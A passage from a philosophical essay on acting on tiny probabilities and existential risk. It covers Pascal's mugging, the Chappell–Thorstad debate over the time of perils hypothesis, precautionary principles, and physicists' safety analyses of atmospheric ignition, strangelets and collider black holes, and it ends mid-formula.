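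The other objection is that drivers do not, or should not, judge each trip separately. Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by only about one in a billion. As with other risks that can be split up, a driver who judged each mile separately and ignored benefits that small would never wear a belt, however far she drove in total. The essay suggests that she should consider her total risk. Her lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, and a policy of wearing a seat belt reduces it substantially. Greaves and MacAskill partly anticipate this objection in a note, where they allow that the tiny benefit may not be why people wear seat belts on short journeys.

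Lewis had noticed something similar about crossing the road. He estimates that failing to look both ways raises the chance of injury by about eight in a million each time. For a person who crosses once a day for 80 years, that comes to about one in five. He therefore revised his rule so that a case does not count as Pascal's mugging if the probability reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

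This kind of grouping helps the driver much more than the donor. If the donor gives $1,000 a year to AI safety for 40 years, her total chance of averting a catastrophe is only one in 2.5 billion. At that rate, she would have to give $100 million to reach one in a million.

To do better, she has to count other people's gifts along with her own. The essay accepts this and concludes that the case for protecting the distant future mostly holds. A $10 gift may do almost nothing alone, but it can be part of a plan in which humanity spends $1 trillion and substantially lowers the risk. A reader objected that a driver controls her own future trips, while a donor has hardly any control over what others give. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, which might include the people creating the danger.

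Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals. They consider someone who gives $10,000 towards a $10 billion effort with a one-in-100,000 chance of success, and put her share of that chance at one in ten billion. The correct figure is one in 100 billion, which makes the difficulty slightly worse. They admit that few ordinary decisions depend on such odds, but are inclined to trust people's intuitions about what society should do and distrust those about very small numbers. A donor who maximises expected value can accept that, but one who doesn't will need some other reason to think of herself as part of the group, such as a duty to do her share.

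### The price of a pint

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests whether realistic dangers differ from magical ones. A mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the descendant's ale also runs a vaccine laboratory, which needs £2 more to pay its electricity bill. He claims that if the descendant buys him a pint, the laboratory will finish the vaccine in time.

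Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the pint one chance in a million of making the difference. The mugger has brought along published research, including Bostrom's estimate of ten quadrillion future lives on Earth. The expected benefit of the pint is then

1/10^9 × 1/10^6 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity will die out early for some other reason, which reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life. The mugger calls this 200 days, although at his figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000. Pascal buys the pint. The mugger then warns him that everything he does, even choosing a supermarket, has some minute chance of causing or preventing extinction, so Pascal will be "mugged" in this way for the rest of his life.

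Yudkowsky's test gives Pascal a reason to refuse the pint, because the whole story is improbable and a million people buying pints would not make the plague any more likely to be real. The size of the probability alone does not give him one. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $1,000 gift to prepare for pandemics has about two chances in 10^15 of preventing extinction. Pascal thinks the pint has one chance in 10^15, and it costs only £2. If he compared only probabilities and prices, he would think the pint a much better bargain than the gift.

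The gift is more sensible because of the evidence behind it. Epidemics have killed millions of people, and stronger health systems can limit their spread, whereas Pascal has only a stranger's word for the plague, the laboratory and the unpaid bill. People who say that real risks are not tiny often rely on this difference in evidence, which would remain even if the risks were much smaller.

### How many future lives the case needs

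A joint effort with a good enough chance of success can be justified without Bostrom's 10^52 lives. If $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people, spending it on a one-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction would save more in expectation as long as extinction would mean the loss of over 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people alive today. The experts cited by Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, the spending would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. That is more than bednets would save, even without counting future generations.

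The search for large asteroids would need a future of about 10^17 lives to do as well as bednets, and other projects could eventually need far more. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes donors who have already funded all the best work and are considering an obscure researcher who might lower the risk by one in 10^20. With 10^24 future lives at stake, expected value still favours the researcher over bednets. The author would ignore so small a chance and buy the bednets, but someone who follows expected value has to fund the researcher, and so still faces the original puzzle about tiny probabilities.

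The case for AI safety also weakens quickly if the estimates are lower. Suppose the risk is one in 100,000 and spending $1 billion would reduce it by only one part in 100,000. The spending then has one chance in ten billion of averting a catastrophe. With 10^14 future lives at stake, it saves 10,000 in expectation, far fewer than the same money spent on bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of estimates unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious. A critic who accepts the lower figures can use the same expected-value calculation and still choose bednets, without objecting to acting on small probabilities.

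## Who must supply evidence, and whether opposite possibilities cancel

A critic may prefer bednets because she thinks the risk of catastrophe is much lower, but she still has to say how low her estimate may be when there is little evidence either way. The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad argued about this online in late 2025. Their main example was the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries.

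The hypothesis matters because preventing extinction gains much less if it is false. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries, so preventing one extinction gains little more than that. If the risk soon falls 100,000-fold, to two in a million per century, humanity can expect to last about 500,000 centuries. Thorstad argued in a 2022 paper that the hypothesis is probably false, and concluded that people who think the present risk is high may have less reason than they suppose to make reducing it an overwhelming priority.

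### A 1 per cent chance of a long future

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that "probably false" is not enough. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent and gives the time of perils hypothesis the remaining 1 per cent. On the figures above, the expected length of the future is

0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 500,000 ≈ 5,004 centuries.

Almost all of this comes from the hypothesis she thinks is almost certainly false. If she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it is false, the answer is still about 504 centuries. Chappell later used the name "best model fallacy" for the mistake of choosing the most likely model of the future and calculating expected value from that model alone.

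He made two qualifications. An equally weighty possibility on the other side could cancel the high stakes, and people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. He is inclined to dismiss Pascal's muggers in this way himself. The second qualification concedes a good deal, because the result depends so heavily on the credence:

| Credence in the time of perils | What it adds to the expected future |
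|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 centuries |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 centuries |
| 1 in 10^15 | less than two seconds |

At a credence of one in 100,000, the hypothesis adds about as much as the four centuries humanity could expect without it. So Chappell is right that Thorstad needed to show more than that the hypothesis is unlikely, but Chappell's own conclusion holds only if the credence is well above one in 100,000.

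### Thorstad's default

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answered in December. He accused Chappell and others of meeting the objection that a claim is implausible and poorly supported by simply giving it a modest probability, without offering new evidence. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims:

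- The risk of existential catastrophe is startlingly high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century.
- It will drop sharply within a few centuries.
- It will drop by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, which means 10,000-fold or 100,000-fold.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad does not think it obvious that all of this together deserves a credence of 1 per cent, or even of one in 10^15. He thinks a strong, specific claim about the distant future should have a negligible probability by default, and that anyone who wants to assign a higher one has to argue for it. This is because there are countless such claims and most of them exclude one another. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1 per cent. As an example, he invents a "time of carols", in which all future people are tied up and forced to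 listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below one in 10^100.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows that most detailed claims about the future must be improbable, not which ones. A particular lottery ticket is also very unlikely to have won until a newspaper prints its number. The default depends, too, on how finely someone divides the future. There are two possibilities if the question is whether the risk will stay low, and thousands if each level of risk in each century counts separately.

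David Mathers, who commented on Thorstad's post, gave better reasons for treating the perils and the carols differently. The carols story is far more specific, and nobody has offered any argument for it, whereas people have argued at length that the present risk is high. Mathers gave most weight to human motives. People generally want not to die and probably always will, so they have a lasting reason to reduce the risk and keep it low. Hardly anyone will ever work to bring about the carols. This motive is the beginning of a mechanism, but it doesn't show that people could keep themselves safe for a million years.

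### Twelve claims at 1 per cent

Thorstad also objects to how often defenders of work on existential risk give "some chance" to a claim. They do so for the time of perils, for enormous future populations, for fanaticism being correct, and for the view that very high stakes override other moral duties. He grants that doing this once might be acceptable but doubts that doing it a dozen times is.

If each claim has a probability of 1 per cent and the claims are independent, the probability that all twelve are true is

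0.01^12 = 1 in 10^24.

How much this reduces the expected number of lives saved depends on the starting estimate. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right and calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would still save 10^28 lives in expectation. Twelve further claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, would reduce that to 10,000 lives, and fourteen would reduce it to one. With Bostrom's more modest estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation, and four such claims would reduce that to one. Someone who uses Monton's threshold would ignore the possibility after only eight claims, because they bring its probability below one in 2 quadrillion.

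The argument depends heavily on the figure of 1 per cent, which Chappell said he meant as an illustration. If twelve independent claims each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be one in 4,096, or about 0.02 per cent.

Independence matters even more. Suppose all twelve claims depend on one background assumption that has a 1 per cent chance of being true, such as that civilisations become very stable once they get past their first dangerous technologies. If the assumption is true, each claim has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is false, each has a chance of one in 1,000. Each claim still has an overall probability of about 1 per cent, but the probability that all twelve are true is about 0.01 × 0.9^12, or one in 350, instead of the one in 10^24 it would be if they were independent.

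Some of Thorstad's claims are independent of each other, and others are connected. Whether fanaticism is correct has nothing to do with how long civilisations last, so multiplying those two probabilities seems fair. The claims about a falling risk and a huge population are more closely connected, since a society that spreads widely might be both safer and larger. Some connections count against the hypothesis. If people have let the risk reach 20 per cent this century, that is some reason to doubt that their descendants will keep it near zero for a billion years.

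Long survival looks like an extreme case of this problem, because a billion years contains 100,000 periods of 10,000 years. If humanity had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all would be one in 10^30,103. *AGB's Quick takes*, by a forum user, instead applies the common rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time can be expected to last a long time more. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old. If it has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, then the 20,000 after that, then the 40,000 after that, and so on, it needs only 16 or 17 successes to last a billion years, and its chance of doing so is about one in 100,000.

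Another reader, tobycrisford, argued that the charge of overconfidence also applied to Chappell. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10 per cent chance must think that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible if humanity gets that far, which sounds as overconfident as giving the hypothesis a chance of one in 10^20. Chappell suggested that the risk might be one in 1,000 in the fiftieth century and halve every century after that, but by the hundredth century it would be about one in 10^18. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall more slowly. If it is one in N in the Nth century, the expected length of the future still grows without limit, and nobody has to claim near-certainty at any point.

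That is true, but the expected number of centuries can grow very slowly. If the risk in century N is exactly one in N from the second century onwards, the chance of surviving N centuries is also one in N, and the expected number of centuries over the next billion years is only about 17. If the risk is half as large in every century, the expected number is about 7,100. A modest disagreement about the risk, here a factor of two, can therefore change the stakes more than 400-fold.

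### Whose prior is the default

Chappell mainly replies that neither side's priors are the default. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, such as what he takes to be Thorstad's confidence that nobody could settle other star systems within the next 2,000 years. He also thinks Carl Shulman has made a reasonable case that civilisation would be stable if it survived the next few centuries. He calls it "just stacking the deck" to treat one's own prior as justified until the other person supplies extensive argument. He adds that a claim can be implausible in the everyday sense and still deserve attention, as when people insure their houses against fire without thinking a fire likely.

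He also said Thorstad had misread him, because he had been explaining how to calculate expected value under uncertainty and had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible.

Thorstad replied on 29 December that he writes his papers for academics, who understand uncertainty and dislike authors who push their own credences on them. He calls the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" so that readers can decide for themselves how weak they are. Most of his readers, he said, find the claims he criticises even less credible than he does, and journals have mostly rejected his papers because referees or editors thought the targets too poor to discuss. He urged Chappell to argue for the disputed claims instead of explaining multiplication.

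Mathers pointed out that an author can withhold his own credence and still tell readers how low theirs would have to be for his objection to succeed. That seems correct, and it is the part of Chappell's criticism that still holds. Referees' opinions are weak evidence about the probability itself, and Mathers noted that leading journals regularly publish philosophers who take the opposite view.

Much of the argument about defaults confuses persuading people with deciding what to do. Chappell and Thorstad each need evidence to change the other's mind. But a government choosing between two programmes has to act on some probability, even if neither philosopher has persuaded the other. Calling that probability "trivial" is not precise enough, because one in 100,000 and one in 10^15 are both trivial in ordinary speech but lead to different choices.

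Supporters of precaution use "burden of proof" in yet another sense. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a conference of scientists and activists in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even when "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Its editors wanted the people who propose an activity to prove that it is safe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, observe that the statement itself does not say who has to prove what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classes this reversal of the burden of proof as a procedural reading of precaution. It determines who must produce evidence before an activity goes ahead, but not how probable people should think the harm is.

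### Many gods

Chappell's first qualification, that opposite possibilities might cancel, comes from the best-known objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief because God might reward it. But God might instead reward people who believe only what the evidence supports, and punish those who believe out of prudence. Some defenders of Pascal would consider only the gods of established religions, but those religions disagree about what God wants.

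If the rewards and punishments are infinite, expected value gives no answer. With finite stakes the calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that belief earns a reward of V, and q the probability that it brings an equally large loss. The expected value of believing is

(p − q) × V.

If p is three in a billion, q is two in a billion and V is a trillion happy days, the result is 1,000 happy days. An invented rival god therefore cancels the wager only if it is just as probable, as Yudkowsky recognized about the mugger.

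Thorstad calls inventing such rivals the naming game. He imagines a god who punishes every believer not named Carol, and a future dictator called Carol who tortures everyone. He says the sensible response to the dictator is to argue that she is implausible, not to invent a benevolent Darryl to balance her. Chappell agrees, and thinks the time of perils is clearly more plausible than its rivals.

One commenter, David T, thought the two men were talking past each other. He read Thorstad as arguing that any particular god is improbable because so many are possible, not that opposite possibilities cancel. The difference matters because a large enough V can still make the wager worthwhile if the number of rivals merely makes p very small, but no V is large enough if p and q are exactly equal.

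Opposite possibilities can also cancel when their probabilities and sizes differ. A 1 per cent chance of saving a million lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, and a 25 per cent chance of losing 40,000 lives offsets it exactly. TFD, another commenter, made this point against Chappell, who replied by distinguishing the stakes that one possibility contributes from the net stakes of all of them. This makes his advice easier to defend but less decisive. He advises people not to ignore a model just because it is unlikely, but they still have to count the other possibilities. He would also give some credence to a model in which economic growth keeps improving lives for a very long time, and to one in which destroying factories and equipment permanently lowers the world's population. Either could make another cause compete with preventing extinction.

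Opposite possibilities cancel in this way only for people who calculate expected value. Someone who refuses to risk ruin will not accept a chance of extinction even if it comes with an equal chance of a wonderful future. She would weigh the risk of extinction only against another risk of ruin.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson made a version of the objection that applies to her too. In a 2002 paper that Turner and Hartzell summarise, he divided precautionary principles into the same three parts as Steel's later template. He then considered a version, the catastrophe principle, in which the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is the weakest possible, requiring only that the activity might, for all anyone knows, cause the damage.

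The principle gives contradictory guidance on genetically modified crops. For all anyone knows, they might cause a worldwide famine, so a government following the principle must ban them. But a new plant disease might also appear that only a modified crop could resist, in which case the ban would cause a worldwide famine, so the government must not ban them. This is the many-gods objection with famine in place of hell. A rule against risking ruin can't settle the choice, because both options carry that risk.

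The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving "greater heed" to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. That would settle a choice between a feared famine and a hoped-for abundance, but it wouldn't help when both options risk famine. Turner and Hartzell also complain that Jonas never says how much more heed prophecies of doom should get.

The obvious fix is to demand more knowledge before the precautionary principle applies. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence this condition requires, the fewer cases of scientific uncertainty the principle covers, and those are the cases people want it for. They call this the threshold problem. Shue's threshold likelihood is one proposed answer, and it intentionally excludes many dangers that alarm people.

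### Hansson's two tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. He looked for a way to sort such arguments without estimating probabilities. The paper discusses nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the molecular scale. Nanotechnology's critics feared self-replicating machines and its admirers hoped for an end to disease, but nobody knew whether either was feasible.

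Hansson doesn't reject all such arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but it is still reasonable to tell him to stop because it might be. But people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. Anyone who considers only the possibilities that others have mentioned, or only those that suit her own opinion, will reason badly.

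Hansson's first test is to look for alternative effects. Critics warned that nanotechnology might produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and if rivals who know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots might prevent a war. The critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and the supporter can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves this argument unresolved. He notes that if the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, the original objection fails, but this doesn't show that anyone should build the robots.

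The second test is to look for other causes of the same harm. Another objection was that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who do not. Such divides already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology would probably create another, including whatever a government funded instead. Stopping nanotechnology would therefore not avoid the harm, so the objection is not a reason to single out nanotechnology.

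The pistol example passes both tests. No hidden benefit of pulling the trigger is as plausible as being shot, and the visitor cannot shoot himself by putting the pistol down. The danger is also less of a bare possibility than it seems, because everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, and the only unknown is whether there is a cartridge in the chamber. That unknown is easy to tolerate because the precaution requires no sacrifice.

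Hansson's first test makes it easy to dismiss a danger, because it treats two possibilities as balanced whenever nobody can tell which is more plausible. Someone who maximises expected value cannot rely on that when the stakes are enormous, because one possibility may still be more plausible than the other even if nobody can tell which.

### When a mechanism breaks the symmetry

A mechanism can give a reason to treat two possibilities differently. Hansson considers the hope that nanotechnology will provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater. Biotechnology might provide them instead, so the hope is no reason to favour nanotechnology unless someone can offer a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it.

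Chappell's more everyday example is the invention of the paperclip. It had consequences that nobody could trace, and some of them may have reduced the number of paperclips. It is still reasonable to expect that the invention increased the number of paperclip-shaped objects that will ever exist, because factories make paperclips and nothing comparable reduces their number. Similarly, he says that a nuclear war might turn out to be for the best in the long run, but that this would be surprising. He allows that some models imply complete ignorance about long-term effects, but thinks that because those models favour neither side, the decision depends on the models that do.

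Opposite possibilities cancel only if ignorance justifies treating them as equally likely. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a discussion of a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, distinguishes two kinds of thin evidence. Nobody knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but the two answers are so alike that a credence of 50 per cent seems right. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste, an onlooker has no such basis for judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers think her credence should then be a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

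When probabilities are ranges, a small advantage for one outcome may not show which outcome is more likely. If the chance that a precaution saves humanity is between one and three in a billion, and the chance that it dooms humanity is in the same range, the difference lies between minus two and plus two in a billion. If a newly discovered mechanism adds half of one in a billion to the first chance, the difference lies between minus 1.5 and plus 2.5 in a billion, so it is still unknown which chance is larger. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this objection to Chappell, and it is strong for anyone who accepts ranges. Elga rejects ranges, partly because a person who uses them could refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit.

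A known mechanism must also lead to the outcome that people care about. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also make a long and miserable one more likely. It may be clear how a vaccine prevents extinction, but preventing extinction makes both futures more likely. Suppose a vaccine lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the future has a 60 per cent chance of being very good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad. The expected benefit is then only a fifth of what it would be if the future were certain to be very good. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, and learning more about viruses would not change that.

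Asteroid defence is a harder case because it could also be misused, so there is a known mechanism on each side. People then have to compare the sizes of the two risks, which again requires probabilities. A mechanism breaks the symmetry most clearly when it leads to one outcome, nothing similar supports the opposite outcome, and its effect is large compared with the effects nobody can trace.

### What would settle the dispute

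Chappell and Thorstad agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a low enough probability would defeat the case for the time of perils, and both think people should compare rival claims on their merits. They could make progress by replacing the single disputed probability with a series of conditional ones: the chance that the present risk is high, the chance that it will fall soon if it is high, the chance that it will fall 100,000-fold if it falls, and the chance that it will then stay that low. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so they can be multiplied even if the claims are not independent.

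Someone who answered 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent would give the whole hypothesis a credence of three in 10,000, which adds 15,000 years to the expected future on the earlier figures. Someone else who answered 1 per cent each time would give it a credence of one in 100 million, which adds six months. The two could then see which step they disagreed about most and look for evidence about it.

Different steps need different evidence. Records of accidents, epidemics and near misses would help to show whether the present risk is closer to 20 per cent or to one in 1,000. Whether the risk will fall depends partly on engineering. For example, settlements on other planets would protect people from an asteroid or a pandemic, but perhaps not from a hostile technology that could follow them. No record can show whether a civilisation stays safe for a million years, so a credence about this last step has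 to rest on an account of what would keep the risk low for so long, and on how much confidence such accounts deserve.

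## How judgements based on mechanisms have turned out

Physicists have several times had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the world. They had no earlier disasters to count, so they worked out how the catastrophe would have to happen and looked for a step that would fail. With other harms, such as cholera, people noticed the damage before anyone could explain it. Both kinds of case help show how far to trust the demand for a known mechanism, although the cases people remember are not a fair sample.

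### Setting the air alight

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release energy that heated the nearby air and caused more fusions, until the whole atmosphere had reacted. Teller's fear had a known mechanism that other physicists could check, unlike Shue's example of the world's oxygen bursting into flame.

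Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, looked at once into whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then made a fuller calculation, and Bethe's account of it in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* is even more emphatic. The first atomic test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report the following year.

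The three physicists started from the fact that the reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy from fusion. In the reaction they feared most, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The air loses energy through its electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give off X-rays as they swerve past them. These X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists calculated that the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

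The physicists called the ratio of energy loss to gain the safety factor. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures, but fell to about 1.6 at 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, which is close to the value of 1 at which the reaction could sustain itself. But they had deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough and that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. They also found that X-rays crossing a large volume of hot air would take still more energy from the electrons.

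A bomb could not come near those conditions anyway. The hot region would have to be at least 57 metres in radius, or the helium nuclei would escape before sharing their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, even if no energy were wasted, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

In 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s partly to find out, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, before a bomb could make them explode. Even then, the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons,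 compared with 50 megatons for the largest ever exploded.

These later results are much better evidence for the physicists' judgement than the atmosphere's survival alone. Still, Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that some more complicated form of burning might be possible, and called further work "highly desirable". Wiescher and Langanke also point out a reaction they did not consider, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of that carbon in the air by the 1960s. This reaction could not have set the atmosphere alight, but the physicists had reached the right answer about the catastrophe with an incomplete list of reactions.

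The physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Yet with about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at his threshold meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

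In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could find no calculation that would have produced Compton's figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that the 1946 analysis did not support any probability, because the necessary conditions could not plausibly arise. This is a point in favour of asking about mechanisms before probabilities, since Compton's figure was much less reliable than the physical argument it was supposed to summarise.

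### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported fears that it might create a "killer strangelet". Ordinary matter is made of electrons and two kinds of quark, and a strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. For one to destroy the Earth, Kent explains, five things would have to be true:

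1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some strangelets are stable enough to last and have a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei.
3. The collider can make them.
4. A new strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down.
5. It absorbs nearby nuclei and grows until it has consumed the planet.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three steps convincing. Kent thinks the last two steps would be plausible if those arguments were wrong. So there was a proposed mechanism for the disaster, but no evidence for its first steps.

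Two groups looked for reassurance that did not depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. If such collisions made killer strangelets often, the Moon would have gone long ago. Busza and colleagues used this fact to set an upper limit on the risk, while Dar and colleagues used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. Each group's answer depended on what it assumed about how strangelets behave. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion:

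| Source of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues had called their result a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected toll is at least as bad. He argued that the limits alone did not show that the collider was safe, but did not claim that the risk was really so high. The true risk could have been anywhere below the limits, including zero.

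In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) looks back on the dispute and says that a limit of 2 in 100,000 still allows about 100,000 expected deaths. The arithmetic is right, but the limit is twice as high as it should be. Kent had corrected it to 1 in 100,000 in a 2015 note, explaining that he had doubled the figure by mistake. The correction does not affect his argument, but the mistake shows how easily an error can get into a risk assessment and stay there.

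Busza and colleagues made a more serious mistake. They originally said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. Kent suspects they were thinking of what would have happened to the Moon if the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster. They assumed the Moon had been through about 10,000 times as many dangerous collisions as the collider would produce. In that case, the Moon's collisions would have produced about 10,000 killer strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been around e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the Moon's collisions would have produced one killer strangelet on average, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−1), or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size.

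After Kent objected, the group withdrew its reassuring remarks and relied more openly on the theoretical case against strangelets. Kent did not dispute that case. He wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and he thought existing policy implied a very low one. British rules for nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million for the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in 10^15 a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about one in 10^22.

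Observations of the Moon could never show that the risk is as low as Kent's standard requires, so anyone who accepts that standard must also rely on theory or leave the collider switched off. The theoretical arguments may well have been good enough, but the physicists had turned to the Moon because they did not want the Earth's safety to depend on theory alone.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

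CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, raised a different fear. In some theories, space has extra dimensions, and high-energy collisions could therefore produce microscopic black holes. If one of these lasted long enough and stayed inside the Earth, it might swallow the planet. Nordmann dismissed this worry as implausible. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined it more carefully in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Whenever they had an argument that the danger could not arise, they supposed that the argument was wrong and looked for another.

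Their first argument is that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly, in about 10^-27 seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and several independent derivations agree. Quantum mechanics also implies, more generally, that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and none seems to protect these black holes.

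If Hawking was wrong and microscopic black holes are stable, cosmic rays would have been making stable ones for billions of years, most of them with an electric charge at first. Charged black holes would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. The collider could still be dangerous only if black holes lost their charge before they stopped, because neutral ones made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, while a few made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. But the process by which black holes would lose their charge depends on the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no theory in which they could do so without also evaporating.

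The physicists then supposed that this had happened anyway. The growth rate of a stable, neutral black hole would depend on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do noticeable damage. If it is larger, the black hole could grow faster, but cosmic rays would then also make black holes on white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop the black holes, which would quickly destroy them. Astronomers see such stars that are at least a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two arguments overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible distance.

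At each step, Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They concluded that there was no significant risk. The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years, and its experiments have looked for microscopic black holes without finding any.

Giddings and Mangano did more than ask whether a mechanism was known. An investigator who relied only on Hawking's prediction could have said, correctly, that there was no known way for a black hole to last. Giddings and Mangano's conclusion is stronger because it does not depend on Hawking having been right.

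### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula of probability theory to show what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

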